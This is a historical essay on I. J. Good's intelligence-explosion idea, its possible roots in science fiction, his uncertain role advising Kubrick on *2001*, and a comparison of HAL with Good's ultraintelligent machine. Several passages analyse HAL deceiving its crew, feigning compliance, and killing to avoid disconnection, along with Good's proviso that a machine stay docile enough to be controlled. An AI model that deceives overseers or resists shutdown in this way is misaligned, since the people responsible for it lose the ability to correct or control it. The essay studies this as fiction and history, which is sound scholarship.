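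Other stories bear more on Good's ideas about control. In "The Machine", people on a distant planet build a thinking machine and tell it to make better versions of itself. It looks after them so well that they lose their intelligence and civility and start to worship it, and it leaves so that they can learn to live without it. In Williamson's "With Folded Hands", robots follow their orders to serve people and keep them from harm so thoroughly that they stop people from doing anything risky, and the inventor finds that he can't change the orders. Eleven years before the IBM lecture, Williamson had described how Good's preferred aim for the machines, serving human beings, could go wrong, but Good did not address the problem in the 1965 paper.

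*A for Andromeda*, a BBC television serial by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and John Elliot, aired in the autumn of 1961. In it, scientists receive a radio message from space with instructions for building a computer, and they build it without knowing what it is for. Good had described the intelligence explosion in 1958, so the serial can't have given him the idea. It could have influenced what he wrote about control in 1965, since its scientists take technical advice from a superior intelligence whose motives they can't check. But Good expected such advice to keep people safe, while in the serial following it endangers them.

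### Ascher's survey

In December 1962, between the two talks on which Good based his paper, *Computers and Automation* published a survey of fictional computers by Marcia Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College. Her bibliography includes 28 works of fiction. She found that machines turning on their makers had been an early theme, citing Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master", from the 1890s, in which a chess-playing automaton strangles its inventor after losing a game. But she wrote that this "no longer seems to be a major theme".

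Ascher suggested two reasons. One was that she had looked only at computers, which usually can't move about, and the rebellious machines of older fiction had become robots. The other was that even the robots had grown more obedient since the 1940s, when Asimov introduced laws that forbade them to harm people. She did find some pessimistic stories, but more of them emphasised that people were responsible for what computers did. In one, a railway's computer causes chaos because someone has left a small detail out of its program. In Clarke's "The Pacifist", from 1957, a computer answers military problems with insults because its designer has fitted a circuit that makes it do so.

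Ascher did not claim that her survey was complete. It leaves out Campbell's stories and even Granholm's, which had appeared in the same magazine. Her judgement about domination was also an impression rather than a count. Still, it suggests that a writer inventing a spaceship's computer in 1964 would not automatically have made it a killer. This slightly strengthens the case that HAL's makers had a particular reason for doing so.

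No computer designs a better computer in any of the plots that Ascher describes. The closest is George R. Price's "The Maker of Computing Machines" (1957), in which an old man builds one series of computers after another, making all the improvements himself. He gives them goals and the ability to change those goals, and realises too late that the next series will also need the goal of benevolence. If her sample is typical, Good's point was also rare in fiction about computers, and much easier to find in stories about robots and alien machines.

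### Fiction or computing

The case that Good took the idea from fiction depends mostly on how his writing changed between 1951 and 1958. His review of Hartree's book has neither a machine-made successor nor an explosion, while his IBM lecture has both. Granholm's story came out between the two, in a magazine that printed an article by Good soon afterwards, and it is about exactly the step he added. He could have taken that step from the story if he read it when it was new. But nothing in the 1962 chapter or the 1965 paper shows when he read it, and he might have found it while looking through the magazine in 1959 or later.

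Fiction was easy to find in *Computers and Automation*. Besides Granholm's and Price's stories, the magazine reprinted Clarke's "The Nine Billion Names of God" in February 1957. In May 1959, in the same volume as Good's article, it published "The Predicting Machine" by J. Anthony Laguna. In the story, the United Nations asks an all-knowing computer to describe the world in 2200, and the answer is "One world under God", because human beings are extinct. Laguna's computer closely resembles Good's United Nations oracle of 1962, but Good had been calling such a machine an oracle since 1951, and anyone who discussed world government at the time was likely to mention the United Nations.

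The magazine's readers worked with computers, as did some of its fiction writers. According to Ptak, Granholm based SUPERVAC on his experience with a big machine at Boeing. Granholm could therefore have got the idea of a computer that designs computers from his work, as Good could have from his own.

The case for computing as the source of the idea starts with the IBM lecture, where Good already discussed systems that improve their own methods of learning. Someone who had thought of such systems would need little help from a story to imagine a machine that designs a better one. Good also had an argument that the stories lack. In "The Last Evolution" the machines improve because aliens invade, and in "The Day of Reckoning" they improve because a committee orders it. In the 1965 paper, the first step towards an explosion follows from the definition of the machine.

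An older case shows that a person could come close to Good's idea by thinking about learning. In about 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a leading economist, described an imaginary robot to a debating club in Cambridge. Its brain was a mass of wheels joined by bands, and when two wheels turned at the same time, the band between them tightened. The robot would learn from the good and bad results of its actions, much as Good expected his machine to. Marshall added that it might make others like itself, with slight variations, and that natural selection would favour those best suited to their surroundings. The paper went unpublished until 1994, according to Taylor and Dorin, so Good is very unlikely to have seen it. But Marshall's robots varied by accident, and he did not suggest that one would deliberately design a better one.

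Similar stories can also come from writers who have not read each other. In Robert Sherman Townes's "Problem for Emmy" (1952), a computer begins typing "Who am I?" over and over without instructions. Asimov later wrote a story called "Question" with a similar ending. In another blog post, Ptak (2011) reports that Asimov admitted the similarity, said he had never read Townes's story, and promised not to reprint his own. Butler thought George Eliot had "cribbed" from *Erewhon* for an 1879 essay on machines that reproduce and evolve, although Taylor and Dorin consider the truth more complicated. Eliot's narrator says such ideas seem to be "flying around in the air with other germs" when someone asks where he got them.

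Good probably reached the explosion through his work on computers and learning, and mentioned science fiction because it was almost the only place where he had seen other people discuss it. He had little to gain from mentioning it in a technical annual, where it could have made him look less serious. He also credited others generously, acknowledging Hebb for the cell assemblies, Newman for the rough paper and an unnamed storyteller for the machine that would not give up its job. If he had knowingly taken the explosion from a story, he would probably have said so. He could still have read about a machine designing its successor and forgotten where, in which case the most likely source is "The Day of Reckoning".

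## Good's work as an adviser to Kubrick, 1964 to 1968

A photograph shows Good with Fred Ordway, the film's technical adviser, at the studios in Borehamwood, just north of London, while Kubrick was making the film there. It is the best evidence that Good had any connection with the production. His biographers and obituarists agree that he advised Kubrick, and there is no good reason to doubt them, but they disagree about when, and none of them reports any specific advice he gave.

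Memos or photographs from the 1960s document a few claims about the film's computer advisers, and people who took part recalled others. Most claims about Good and the film come from writers who were not there and who repeat them without giving a source.

### Seven accounts of the date

Three of the seven accounts of Good's advisory work are newspaper obituaries from 2009: The Telegraph's unsigned *Professor Jack Good*, David McKittrick's *Jack Good* in The Independent, and Dan van der Vat's obituary in The Guardian. Virginia Tech published three more: its *In Memoriam* notice, its library's note on Good's life, and a later profile, *Legends*. The seventh is Cox's entry in the Oxford Dictionary of National Biography.

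| Account | When Good advised Kubrick | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| The Independent | While Kubrick was researching the film | None |
| The Guardian | While Kubrick was making it | None |
| Virginia Tech library | Before Good moved to America in 1967 | None |
| Virginia Tech, *In Memoriam* | In 1967, on a brief trip to Hollywood | None |
| Virginia Tech, *Legends* | Apparently in 1967 | None |
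| The Telegraph | Among his first assignments in America | None |
| Cox | "Much later" | A list for the whole entry |

At least two of these accounts are not independent. Virginia Tech's notice and the Telegraph's obituary both say an early codebreaking machine was "highly unreliable, and thus required extensive statistical work". One writer must have copied the other, or both copied someone else. The university had employed Good for decades, so it is more likely to be the original source. The phrase "first assignments in America" is then probably another description of the trip to Hollywood, which leaves only one source, not two, for a date after the move.

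The Telegraph's obituary contains other mistakes about the film. It describes the film as an adaptation of Clarke's novel, although Kubrick and Clarke developed the two together. It also states that Clarke quoted Good's paper, but the passage only mentions Good's name.

The trip to Hollywood is doubtful because Kubrick made the film in England. He did show it to MGM's executives at Culver City, near Hollywood, according to Scraps from the Loft, a film website, but by then it was too late for advice on how to shoot it. Perhaps whoever wrote the notice knew that Good had worked on a famous film and used "Hollywood" loosely.

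Cox's "much later" is hard to date. It follows his account of Good's Oxford fellowship, which ended in 1967, but the advice can't have come much later than the fellowship because the film opened less than nine months after Good left England. Cox was probably counting from the early 1950s, which he had described a few lines before. He was a statistician himself and listed "personal knowledge" among his sources, so he may have heard about the film from Good. He also listed all three newspaper obituaries.

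The library's account that Good advised Kubrick before emigrating fits the photograph best. But it is still secondhand, since its writer admits to not having known who Good was and had evidently read the obituaries.

### Why the date matters

Good could have influenced what HAL does if he talked to Kubrick while the script could still change, but by the end of production he could hardly have changed more than HAL's wording or the look of a display.

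Kubrick wrote to Clarke in 1964 about making a "really good" science fiction film. Film Stories' *Stanley Kubrick* lists the three subjects he proposed: the reasons for believing in intelligent life elsewhere, the effect its discovery would have on Earth, and the exploration of the Moon and Mars. Thinking machines were not among them. Good returned to England from the United States that year to take up his Oxford fellowship.

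The film was first announced early in 1965, with a budget of $5 million and the title *Journey beyond the Stars* (Hall, *Introduction to 2001*, 2011). Shooting began that December, although Kubrick still did not know how he would handle some important scenes, including the ending (Science Friday, *50 Years Ago*, 2018). An adviser who arrived after shooting began could therefore still have affected the story.

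The Elstree Project's *2001* (2026) lists the three stages at Borehamwood where Kubrick shot most of HAL's scenes. The pod bay, where the astronauts try to talk without HAL hearing them, was on Stage 1. Stage 4 held the centrifuge, the huge rotating set for the crew's living quarters. HAL's "brain room", where Bowman disconnects it, was on Stage 6. Kubrick had shot most of the astronauts' scenes by the middle of 1966 and spent much of the remaining time on special effects. The actor Douglas Rain recorded HAL's final voice late in the production, so Kubrick could adjust the dialogue long after he had filmed the action.

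A memo from Kubrick shows that HAL's breakdown was one of the story's main themes by 31 August 1966. Good did not reach Virginia until 7 July 1967, and the film premiered on 3 April 1968. If the Telegraph's date is right, Good joined the film about a year or more after Kubrick had decided that the computer would go mad. He can't then have given Kubrick the idea as an adviser, but he might have if the Independent's date is right.

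### Dating the photograph

Banks printed the photograph with no date and a caption indicating only that the film was in production. He placed it beside Good's account of his Oxford fellowship, which suggests that he or Good connected it with the fellowship years.

Ordway's movements help to date the picture. On 22 January 1965 he and the artist Harry Lange met Clarke at the Harvard Club in New York and learned about the film, according to another article on Scraps from the Loft. Clarke then contacted Kubrick, and the four men met. Ordway worked on the production for about two years, so he would have finished in early 1967, or in the middle of that year if the two years began when he moved to England. Either way, he had finished by about the time Good emigrated. The picture therefore almost certainly dates from Good's time at Oxford, when he could have made a day trip to Borehamwood.

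On 22 September 1965 Kubrick wrote that the production was "badly in need" of a computer expert, which suggests that Good was not yet helping. Good was also abroad for part of 1966, as a visiting professor at a summer research institute in Melbourne. His visit or visits therefore most likely took place between the autumn of 1965 and the first half of 1967.

A visit in early 1967 would reconcile several of the accounts. Virginia Tech's notice would be correct about the year, though not the country, and the library would be correct that Good advised Kubrick before he moved. HAL's breakdown would also have been in the story before Good arrived. But a visit in the winter of 1965–66 fits the photograph equally well, and the Independent's version better. A dated letter would establish when he visited. Kubrick's papers are at the University of the Arts London, and Good's, which include some correspondence,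 are at Virginia Tech.

### The "mad computer expert"

In September 1965, Kubrick sent a memo to Roger Caras, vice-president of his production company, Hawk Films, asking for a computer expert to "be around" and advise on the dialogue and jargon for the computer scenes. He wanted someone with an eye on the future of computers, not a "stick-in-the-mud", and asked whether IBM could assign somebody from England as a part-time liaison. The British Film Institute reproduced the memo in *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’*.

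This could be a description of Good. He lived in England, his paper on the ultraintelligent machine came out that year, and he was not a stick-in-the-mud. IBM had hired him for a few weeks to evaluate the perceptron and had later offered him a job, which he told Banks he declined "after much deliberation". Someone at the company could have passed on his name.

But the memo does not mention Good, and Kubrick asked IBM to assign someone, which normally means an employee. At most, it shows that Kubrick was looking for someone like Good when Good was available. It also suggests that the job was to make the talk about computers sound right, not to help with the plot.

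Kubrick could also have found Good in other ways. Good's article "The Human Preserve" had appeared in *Spaceflight*, the magazine of the British Interplanetary Society, which Clarke had once chaired. Ordway had his own reason to be interested in Good because he was writing *Intelligence in the Universe*, a book that Kubrick read. Good was also easy to come across in England at the time. He gave talks on the BBC's Third Programme, and in 1965 he wrote about the board game Go for *New Scientist* and sat on the founding committee of a society for research on artificial intelligence.

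In his Guardian obituary of Good, van der Vat offered a simpler explanation. Because Good had written the 1965 paper and "Logic of Man and Machine", from the same year, he "must have seemed the obvious man" to consult. Van der Vat worded this as a guess, but an online reference article that cites the obituary presents it as fact, stating that Kubrick consulted Good on supercomputers because of those two works. The guess may well be correct, but someone who read only that article would think there was evidence of Kubrick's reasons.

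### IBM

The evidence for IBM's involvement is much better. Besides the request for an expert, it includes a memo of 31 August 1966 in which Kubrick asked Caras whether IBM knew that the story featured a "psychotic computer". Kubrick did not want to get anyone into trouble or make the company feel swindled, and he asked for "the exact status of things with IBM". His worry makes sense only if IBM had been helping and might not have known how the story turned out.

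According to the BFI, Kubrick consulted IBM on details for HAL. The two memos document the relationship but do not identify any feature of HAL that came from IBM. HAL's breakdown very probably did not, since Kubrick was afraid of how the company would react.

HAL's name is a possible exception, at least as a joke. Each of its letters comes just before the corresponding letter of IBM in the alphabet. Clarke and Kubrick both denied that this was deliberate and said that the name came from "heuristic" and "algorithmic", which describe ways of solving problems. Nathan Abrams doubts them, and in *What Was HAL?* he treats the director's denial as an example of Kubrick's habitual misdirection.

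The coincidence is less surprising than it looks. Of the 17,576 possible three-letter names, only HAL has each letter one place before IBM's in the alphabet. But few of the others sound like a man's name, and people would have been just as impressed if the letters had come one place after IBM's or had matched another computer company's. The pattern is still some evidence that the choice was deliberate, to be weighed against the denials of two men who had a reason to avoid offending IBM.

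### Ordway and Minsky

Ordway was a friend of Clarke's who had worked with Wernher von Braun at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, according to the Los Angeles Times (2014). His work on the film covered far more than computers. He later recalled that he and Lange had insisted on knowing what every component of the spacecraft was for, down to the labels on individual buttons and the diagnostic data on the screens. More than fifty organisations gave the production technical advice.

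This suggests an ordinary explanation for the photograph. Ordway may have shown Good round the sets, possibly without Kubrick, and asked him whether the displays looked plausible. That would have been real advice on the film, and would also explain why nobody remembered the details.

The film's main adviser on artificial intelligence was reportedly Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a founder of the field. Unlike Good, he left his own account of the work, in a recorded interview with the film-maker Christopher Sykes, *Advising Stanley Kubrick on "2001"*. He was also reportedly nearly killed while consulting on the film, so he presumably visited the sets. His own recollection therefore supports his role, though he had credit to gain from a celebrated film.

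Kubrick said he agreed with computer theorists who thought that highly intelligent machines able to learn from experience would inevitably develop emotions such as fear, love, hate and envy. He thought such a machine would eventually be liable to mental disorders too, as HAL is.

Good could have been one of these theorists. He expected his machine to learn from experience, and in the 1965 paper he wondered whether it might feel pain. McKittrick reports that Good maintained for years that computers could have personality traits. But Minsky could also have been one of them, and Kubrick may have been thinking of something he had read. The distinctive part of Good's argument is that a machine could design better machines, and that ability is separate from emotion.

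### The abandoned prologue

Kubrick originally meant to open the film with about ten minutes of scientists talking about life on other worlds. His assistant Anthony Frewin recalled that Kubrick worried audiences would take *2001* for another film about bug-eyed monsters, and wanted to show them that serious people took the subject seriously. Poole writes in *Myth of Progress* that Kubrick and Clarke had a larger aim, to prepare the public for first contact with another intelligence, which many people then expected space travel to bring about.

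In 1966 Caras sent invitations that Kubrick had written to people on a list that Ordway had helped draw up. Hunt (2006) recounts in *Are We Alone?* that Caras then travelled the world with a 35-millimetre camera to interview them. Poole refers to dozens of interviews, but Film Stories and *2001*, Barnes's newspaper article on the interviews' publication, both give the number as 21. Kubrick dropped the prologue immediately after the screening at Culver City. According to Hunt, the footage has since disappeared and only transcripts survive. Frewin edited them as a book, also called *Are We Alone?*.

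Film Stories names five of the people whom Caras invited: the astronomers Harlow Shapley and Frank Drake, the biochemist Alexander Oparin, the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the psychologist B. F. Skinner. A blog post, *Fiction’s Most Realistic Vision of Our Astrobiological Future?* (2009), adds the physicist Freeman Dyson and Minsky. Good is not one of these seven, but he would have suited the list and could be among the other 14. Minsky's inclusion shows that the list was open to people who worked on artificial minds, and Ordway, who helped to compile it, met Good at some point during the production.

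Unlike the obituaries, an interview with Good would preserve his own words from 1966. It would not by itself show that he had advised on HAL, since Caras asked about extraterrestrial life and Kubrick had already made a mad computer one of his themes by that August. But it might explain how the story of his consulting grew, because someone who knew that Kubrick's company had interviewed Good for *2001* could easily have described him as an adviser. The photograph is slight evidence that this is not the whole explanation, since Caras took his camera to the interviewees and Good would not have needed to go to Borehamwood to take part.

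### Good's own silence

Good had several opportunities to describe his work for Kubrick but seems to have said little about it. When Banks asked him in 1993 how he came to Oxford and why he left, he talked about the Atlas computer and his work at Trinity College, some of which was on a "five-year plan" for chess programming. He did not mention the film, though the photograph of him at the studios is printed on the same page. Kubrick might naturally have asked him about chess, since HAL beats Poole at it in the film, but there is no evidence that he did.

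The film is also missing from Good's curriculum vitae of 2004. He listed a few weeks of consulting for IBM, an evaluation of Edinburgh's machine intelligence department in 1967, and a place among "The Hundred Most Intriguing People of 2002". He even recorded that he had turned down the title of "Most Admired Man of the Decade", so modesty doesn't explain the omission. He would probably have included a formal appointment with Stanley Kubrick. The omission suggests that his work on the film was brief or informal, perhaps no more than a visit and some conversation.

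The IEEE Computer Society's page also mentions no work for Kubrick. Its author had evidently been in touch with Good, because it includes several of his corrections and comments. The one about *2001* concerns a date in Clarke's novel, which Good wished had been ten years later.

McKittrick found a remark Good made about his own computer that sounds like a comment on HAL. "My computer tells lies and often forces me to shut down improperly", Good complained, adding that people would call such behaviour neurotic in a human being. The computer was probably a desktop machine from around the 1990s. He must have made the joke long after the film, so it isn't evidence of what he said to Kubrick.

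## HAL compared with Good's machine

The ship's computer was helpful for much of the time that Clarke and Kubrick worked on the story. They had given it a voice and a job well before Kubrick asked for a computer expert in September 1965. It went mad in Clarke's draft less than four months after that request, so an adviser who arrived promptly could have suggested the breakdown. But HAL never designs a better machine, and the ability to do so distinguishes Good's ultraintelligent machine from most of the dangerous computers in fiction.

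### From Athena to HAL

Clarke kept a log while he worked with Kubrick. He printed extracts from it in *The Lost Worlds of 2001*, a 1972 book that also contains chapters they had discarded. These entries concern the computer and the deaths of the crew:

| Date | What Clarke recorded |
|---|---|
| 20 June 1964 | He starts on "the robot sequence" |
| 6 August 1964 | Kubrick suggests making the computer female and calling her Athena |
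| 8 March 1965 | He is fighting Kubrick's wish to bring Poole "back from the dead" |
| 3 May 1965 | He finishes a first draft in which the antenna runs away |
| 15 October 1965 | Kubrick decides that everyone aboard except Bowman will die |
| 8 January 1966 | The computer starts "going nuts" |
| 15 March 1966 | Kubrick asks him for narration about HAL's breakdown |

The blogger mmcirvin (2023), in *Arthur C. Clarke, The Lost Worlds of 2001*, traces HAL from a robot named Socrates to Athena, a computer without a body. Both were generally helpful, and mmcirvin suspects that Clarke would never have written the struggle with HAL without Kubrick. Smithsonian magazine's *2001: A Space Odyssey's HAL 9000 Was Originally a Female* quotes an early description of the ship in which the computer takes spoken instructions, replies in a synthesised female voice, and keeps a log of the voyage, adding its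 own entries to Bowman's.

The computer was renamed HAL sometime between August 1964 and March 1966. Clarke published only extracts, with no entry about the change, so the name may be much older than its first dated appearance.

Poole's death was probably in the story before the computer became his killer. In the published novel, Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL rams Poole with a space pod that then tows his body away, and Bowman reflects that Poole will be the first man to reach Saturn. Two of the discarded chapters are titled "Runaway" and "First Man to Jupiter", so Clarke seems to have thought of the same grim irony when the ship was still going to Jupiter and the computer was still harmless. If so, he and Kubrick made HAL a murderer partly by making him the cause of an accident they had already written. The faulty antenna was also in the story by May 1965.

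There is no dated record of Good's involvement in the production, and the photograph of him at Borehamwood is probably from the autumn of 1965 or later. By then the story included a talking computer, Poole's death and a failed antenna, but not yet the deaths of the other astronauts or the computer's breakdown.

In the log, Clarke called Kubrick's decision to kill all but one of the crew drastic but right, because "Odysseus was the sole survivor". Two days later, the two men were laughing over a version in which the hibernation chambers were empty because all the trainees had lost their nerve. They had evidently not yet decided that the computer would kill the sleeping crew. Clarke wrote the computer's breakdown on 8 January, about ten days after filming was due to start, and admitted that being alone in the house with an electric typewriter scared him.

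Good could have visited in the weeks between. In his entries for that autumn, Clarke mentions meeting an anthropologist, an astronaut and a NASA administrator, but not Good. This is weak evidence that Good wasn't there, because Clarke warned that he had been too busy to record more than a small fraction of events. A better reason for doubt comes from Minsky, Kubrick's other expert, who recalled that Kubrick told him nothing exact about the story and wanted only to get the background right. For example, Kubrick asked him whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. If Kubrick was as secretive with Good, Good had little chance to suggest that the computer should go mad.

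According to the log, Kubrick was choosing a name for the computer in August 1964, more than a year before he looked for an expert, and Clarke was writing its scenes. Abrams even argues that Kubrick took more care over HAL's character than over the human characters. At most, Good could have contributed to the story of HAL's breakdown. Some writers have nevertheless given him most of the credit for HAL. In an article reproduced on Longterm Wiki, apparently from the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, the writer doubts that Kubrick or Clarke "had much to do with the creation of HAL" and attributes it to Good.

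### Point by point

Clarke describes HAL's abilities in much more detail in the novel than Kubrick shows in the film, so the novel offers the better comparison.

| | Good's ultraintelligent machine | HAL in the novel |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity | Can do most of what a human brain does, much faster and more reliably |
| Successors | Can design better machines | Designs nothing |
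| Improvement | Leads to an intelligence explosion | Shows no sign of becoming more intelligent |
| Obedience | Good makes it a condition and does not promise it | HAL follows orders until they conflict and it faces disconnection |
| Control | The machine tells people how to control it | People already have a method, and HAL tries to stop them using it |

HAL passes Turing's test with ease and could win every game of chess, although its programmers have it lose half the time to protect the crew's morale. But it is a poor strategist. It draws suspicion by reporting faults in working equipment, and it loses the ship to one man, David Bowman. By Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine would be better than Bowman at planning the fight, as at every other intellectual task, so his victory over one would be hard to believe.

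The novel comes closest to an intelligence explosion in a remark about the history of computing. Clarke puts the first breakthrough in the 1940s, with electronic valves, the next in the 1960s, with microelectronics, and the one that made HAL possible in the 1980s. He adds that another now seemed imminent and "already worried a great many people", who may have feared machines far cleverer than HAL. But the breakthroughs come every twenty years rather than at an accelerating pace, and Clarke does not suggest that machines would make the next one.

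Good expected people to learn from the machine how to control it, but in Clarke's story, Bowman's instructors have already taught him how to disconnect HAL, though none of them imagined that he would need to. He can't just cut the power, because HAL has six separate supplies and a nuclear backup, and the ship can't run without its automatic functions. Instead, he pulls out memory blocks from panels with labels such as "Cognitive Feedback" and "Ego-Reinforcement" until only those functions remain.

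The labels on HAL's panels fit awkwardly with Clarke's claim that a brain like HAL's is far too complex for anyone to understand, since somebody must have known enough to write them. The two don't quite contradict each other, because a surgeon can know what a patient will lose with a piece of brain without knowing how that piece works, and Bowman thinks of disconnecting HAL as a lobotomy. People could similarly keep crude control over a machine they don't understand, as long as they can still reach its panels.

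HAL also shows that obedience can be misleading evidence of docility. After Poole's death, Bowman asks for manual control of the hibernation chambers. HAL refuses, citing a rule that it must take command if the crew are dead or incapacitated, and suggests that Bowman take a stress pill. When Bowman threatens to disconnect it, HAL tells him that he is "certainly the boss" and hands over the controls. Minutes later it opens the airlock doors and lets the air out of the ship.

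### Why HAL breaks down

In the novel, HAL's trouble begins with a security rule that seems sensible. The planners want to keep the mission's purpose secret, so they don't tell Bowman and Poole, who will appear on television during the first weeks of the flight and might reveal it through their voice or manner. The three scientists in hibernation know the purpose but can't reveal it while they are asleep. HAL also knows it, and has to talk to Bowman and Poole every day.

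HAL exists only to carry out its program, and deliberate error is unthinkable to it. Hiding the truth gives it a feeling that Clarke compares to guilt, and it begins to make mistakes that it can't admit, just as some neurotics can't see their own symptoms. Because Mission Control constantly checks HAL's performance by radio, the link with Earth becomes "the voice of a conscience". HAL tries to break the link without admitting it even to itself, which is why the faults it reports are in the antenna.

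Mission Control diagnoses a "programming conflict" and starts telling the astronauts how to disconnect HAL, but the antenna swings away from Earth in the middle of the instructions. HAL thinks disconnection means death because it has never slept and does not know it could wake again. It decides to remove the people who threaten it and then continue the mission alone, as its orders require in an extreme emergency.

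Kubrick twice considered explaining this in the film but decided against it both times. In March 1966 he requested a "poetic" narration, "three minutes" long. Clarke sent it the same day, but Kubrick never used it. He also cut a second HAL that, in an undated draft, introduces itself to Bowman as "Hal's friend" and explains what is wrong with the first. The Archives Hub quotes this draft on its page about Kubrick's papers.

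The film contains one large clue to HAL's behavior. As Bowman finishes disconnecting HAL, a recorded briefing reveals that HAL alone, of those awake on the ship, had known the real purpose of the mission. A viewer can work out the novel's explanation from this, but the film fits other explanations equally well. HAL may have made a mistake about the antenna unit and killed to avoid the consequences, or it may have had the kind of mental disorder that Kubrick expected in any highly intelligent machine with emotions.

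None of these explanations depends on an intelligence explosion. HAL could have killed the crew even if Good was wrong and no machine could ever design a better one, because it controlled the pods, the doors, the antenna and the air supply, and had a reason to use them. A much less intelligent computer with those controls could also have opened the doors.

Mission Control has two other HAL 9000s, and both correctly diagnose the fault. They are presumably just as intelligent as the one on *Discovery*. The important difference seems to be that nobody has told them to deceive the people they work with. In Clarke's explanation, much of the blame therefore falls on the planners, as it does in many of the stories about computers in Ascher's survey.

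HAL's intelligence does explain why people gave it so much control. It ran the ship better than they could, and Poole and Bowman joke that they are only its caretakers. This explanation assumes only that people will put a machine in charge of a job it does well.

HAL's breakdown also exposes a gap in Good's proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell "us" how to keep it under control, as if everyone who gave it orders would want the same thing. HAL's planners want it to keep a secret while its crew want accurate reports, so it can't fully obey both. Even a machine successfully trained to obey might fail in this way, and greater intelligence would not reconcile the orders.

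### The passage about Minsky and Good

Good enters the novel in chapter 16, where Clarke explains how engineers came to build machines like HAL. By the 1960s, they could have fitted an artificial mind into something the size of a desk, but they didn't know how to construct one. In the 1980s, Minsky and Good showed how "neural networks could be generated automatically", or "self replicated", to suit any learning program. Engineers could now grow an artificial brain much as a human brain develops, although they would never know exactly how it worked and didn't need to.

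The Telegraph obituary claims that Clarke "quoted" Good's 1965 paper to explain how HAL had "acquired a mind of its own". The passage in the novel neither quotes nor mentions the paper. It credits Good with a fictional discovery, set more than a decade after the novel came out. The IEEE Computer Society more accurately writes that Clarke "used Good's name". The obituary's writer may have confused the novel with an article by Clarke from the same year, which does quote Good.

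Still, Clarke probably took more from Good than his name. He linked Good with neural networks, and Good's best-known claim, about machines that design machines, would not alone have given him an obvious reason to do so. Clarke, or whoever told him about Good, seems to have known what most of the 1965 paper was about.

The idea of building a brain without understanding it also recalls Good's IBM lecture. HAL's education resembles Good's plans too. HAL learns perfect English in the few weeks of its "electronic childhood", and its last words in the novel are a greeting to its first instructor, Dr Chandra. But Turing had also wanted to educate a machine like a child, and Clarke mentions him three paragraphs after the passage about Minsky and Good.

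Another possible trace of the 1965 paper is the joke that ends Clarke's account of artificial brains. He repeats "the old jest" that it would always be easier to make organic ones by unskilled labour, which he thinks was beginning to sound hollow. Good had answered almost the same joke in his paper, where he quoted Bowden's remark about making human brains by the usual method. Clarke could have found it there, but he calls it old, and a joke about sex and computers could have reached him in other ways.

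The details of the passage resemble Good's work less closely. Good did not propose self-replicating networks, and Clarke uses nothing from the subassembly theory, which takes up much of the paper. Clarke was also careless about the history of computing. In the same chapter he has Turing settle the question of machine thought in the 1940s, although Turing published his test in 1950. Clarke may have known Good's work only from a summary, perhaps from Ordway or Minsky, and chosen two real names to make an invented discovery sound plausible.

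The novel does not include the explosion argument. Its phrase "self replicated" describes copying, which would produce another HAL, while the explosion requires a better machine. Clarke's networks grow to fit a learning program that somebody supplies. On the evidence of the novel, he borrowed Good's general approach to building a mind, growing a network and teaching it, but left out Good's prediction of what such a mind would do next.

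According to the IEEE Computer Society, Good later wished that Clarke had written "1990s" instead of "1980s". Perhaps he only wanted ten more years for the prediction to come true, since the 1980s had ended without a HAL. HAL becomes operational on 12 January 1997, so the change would have left Minsky and Good only a few years to make their discovery and the engineers even less time to use it. According to the society's page, the odyssey might have needed to move to 2011.

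### Clarke's article in Playboy

Clarke knew the explosion argument by December 1968, when he published *The Mind of the Machine* in Playboy, eight months after the film opened. He wrote that once machines become intelligent, there will be "a kind of chain reaction" as they improve themselves. A generation of computers might last only a few months, and after very few generations the intelligent machine would give way to the ultraintelligent one. He introduced Good, mentioned his paper "Can an Android Feel Pain?", and reported Good's belief that the survival of civilisation might depend on building such machines.

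Clarke also quoted Good's claim about the last invention but left out the condition that the machine be docile. He did acknowledge the danger, quoting Good's remark that building the machine would be "playing with fire", and that fire had helped people keep the other animals at bay. Clarke replied that this time "we may be the 'other animals'". He also quoted Minsky, who thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop, and who left open whether people could keep control of them.

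Even so, Clarke expected things to turn out well. He imagined people living as nomads in a world that had mostly gone back to wilderness, while the ultraintelligent machines pursued their own purposes under the sea or in space. He foresaw "no areas of conflict". The article describes nothing like HAL's breakdown and does not mention HAL or the film. For a frightening example, Clarke used a story by Fredric Brown about a supercomputer that makes sure nobody can cut off its power, then announces that it is God.

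Clarke's article was published after the film, but he seems to have drafted at least part of it earlier. He describes Good as "of Trinity College, Oxford", which Good left in the summer of 1967. Clarke could have copied this affiliation from an old paper, but he also remarks that computers in California and Moscow are playing chess as he writes. This sounds like the match that programs at Stanford University and a Moscow institute played by telegraph from late 1966 into 1967. If so, Clarke knew Good's argument while Kubrick was still working on the film.

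That would still be about a year too late to explain HAL's breakdown, which Clarke wrote in January 1966. He may have known the argument by then, but the article doesn't show that he did. The article is more relevant to the novel, which New American Library did not publish until the summer of 1968. Clarke and Kubrick were still arguing over revisions in mid-1966, and Kubrick refused to sign the contract with their first publisher, Delacorte Press, which had to break up the type it had already set. Clarke therefore probably had time to add a sentence about machines that design their successors to a chapter that already named Good.

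The article's omission of HAL is harder to interpret. If Clarke had thought of HAL as an example of Good's machine, the article was an obvious place to say so, since its readers might have just seen the film. But if he wrote most of it in 1967, before the film came out, he had good reason not to give away the plot.

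## Good's later writings and his reported pessimism, 1970 to 2009

In 1970, about two years after the film opened, Good wrote about the ultraintelligent machine again. By then he was worrying about how people could stop it, and he described human extinction as a possible result. Nearly three decades later, he reportedly wrote that he suspected extinction would happen.

### The 1970 article

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, published in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, Good (1970) used the history of computing to predict its future. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five still to come. He also repeated his argument that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades.

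In 1970 Good gave the date as "c. 1994 ± 10". Open Philanthropy describes this as pushing his forecast back, which is true compared with his 1962 guess of 1978. The machine had been 16 years away then and was now 24 years away. But the new date fits the 1965 paper well enough. If "± 10" means one standard deviation of a bell curve, the chance of a machine by the end of 2000 was roughly three in four, which is "more probable than not". On the same reading, there was only about a 7 per cent chance that nobody would have built one by the time Good died.

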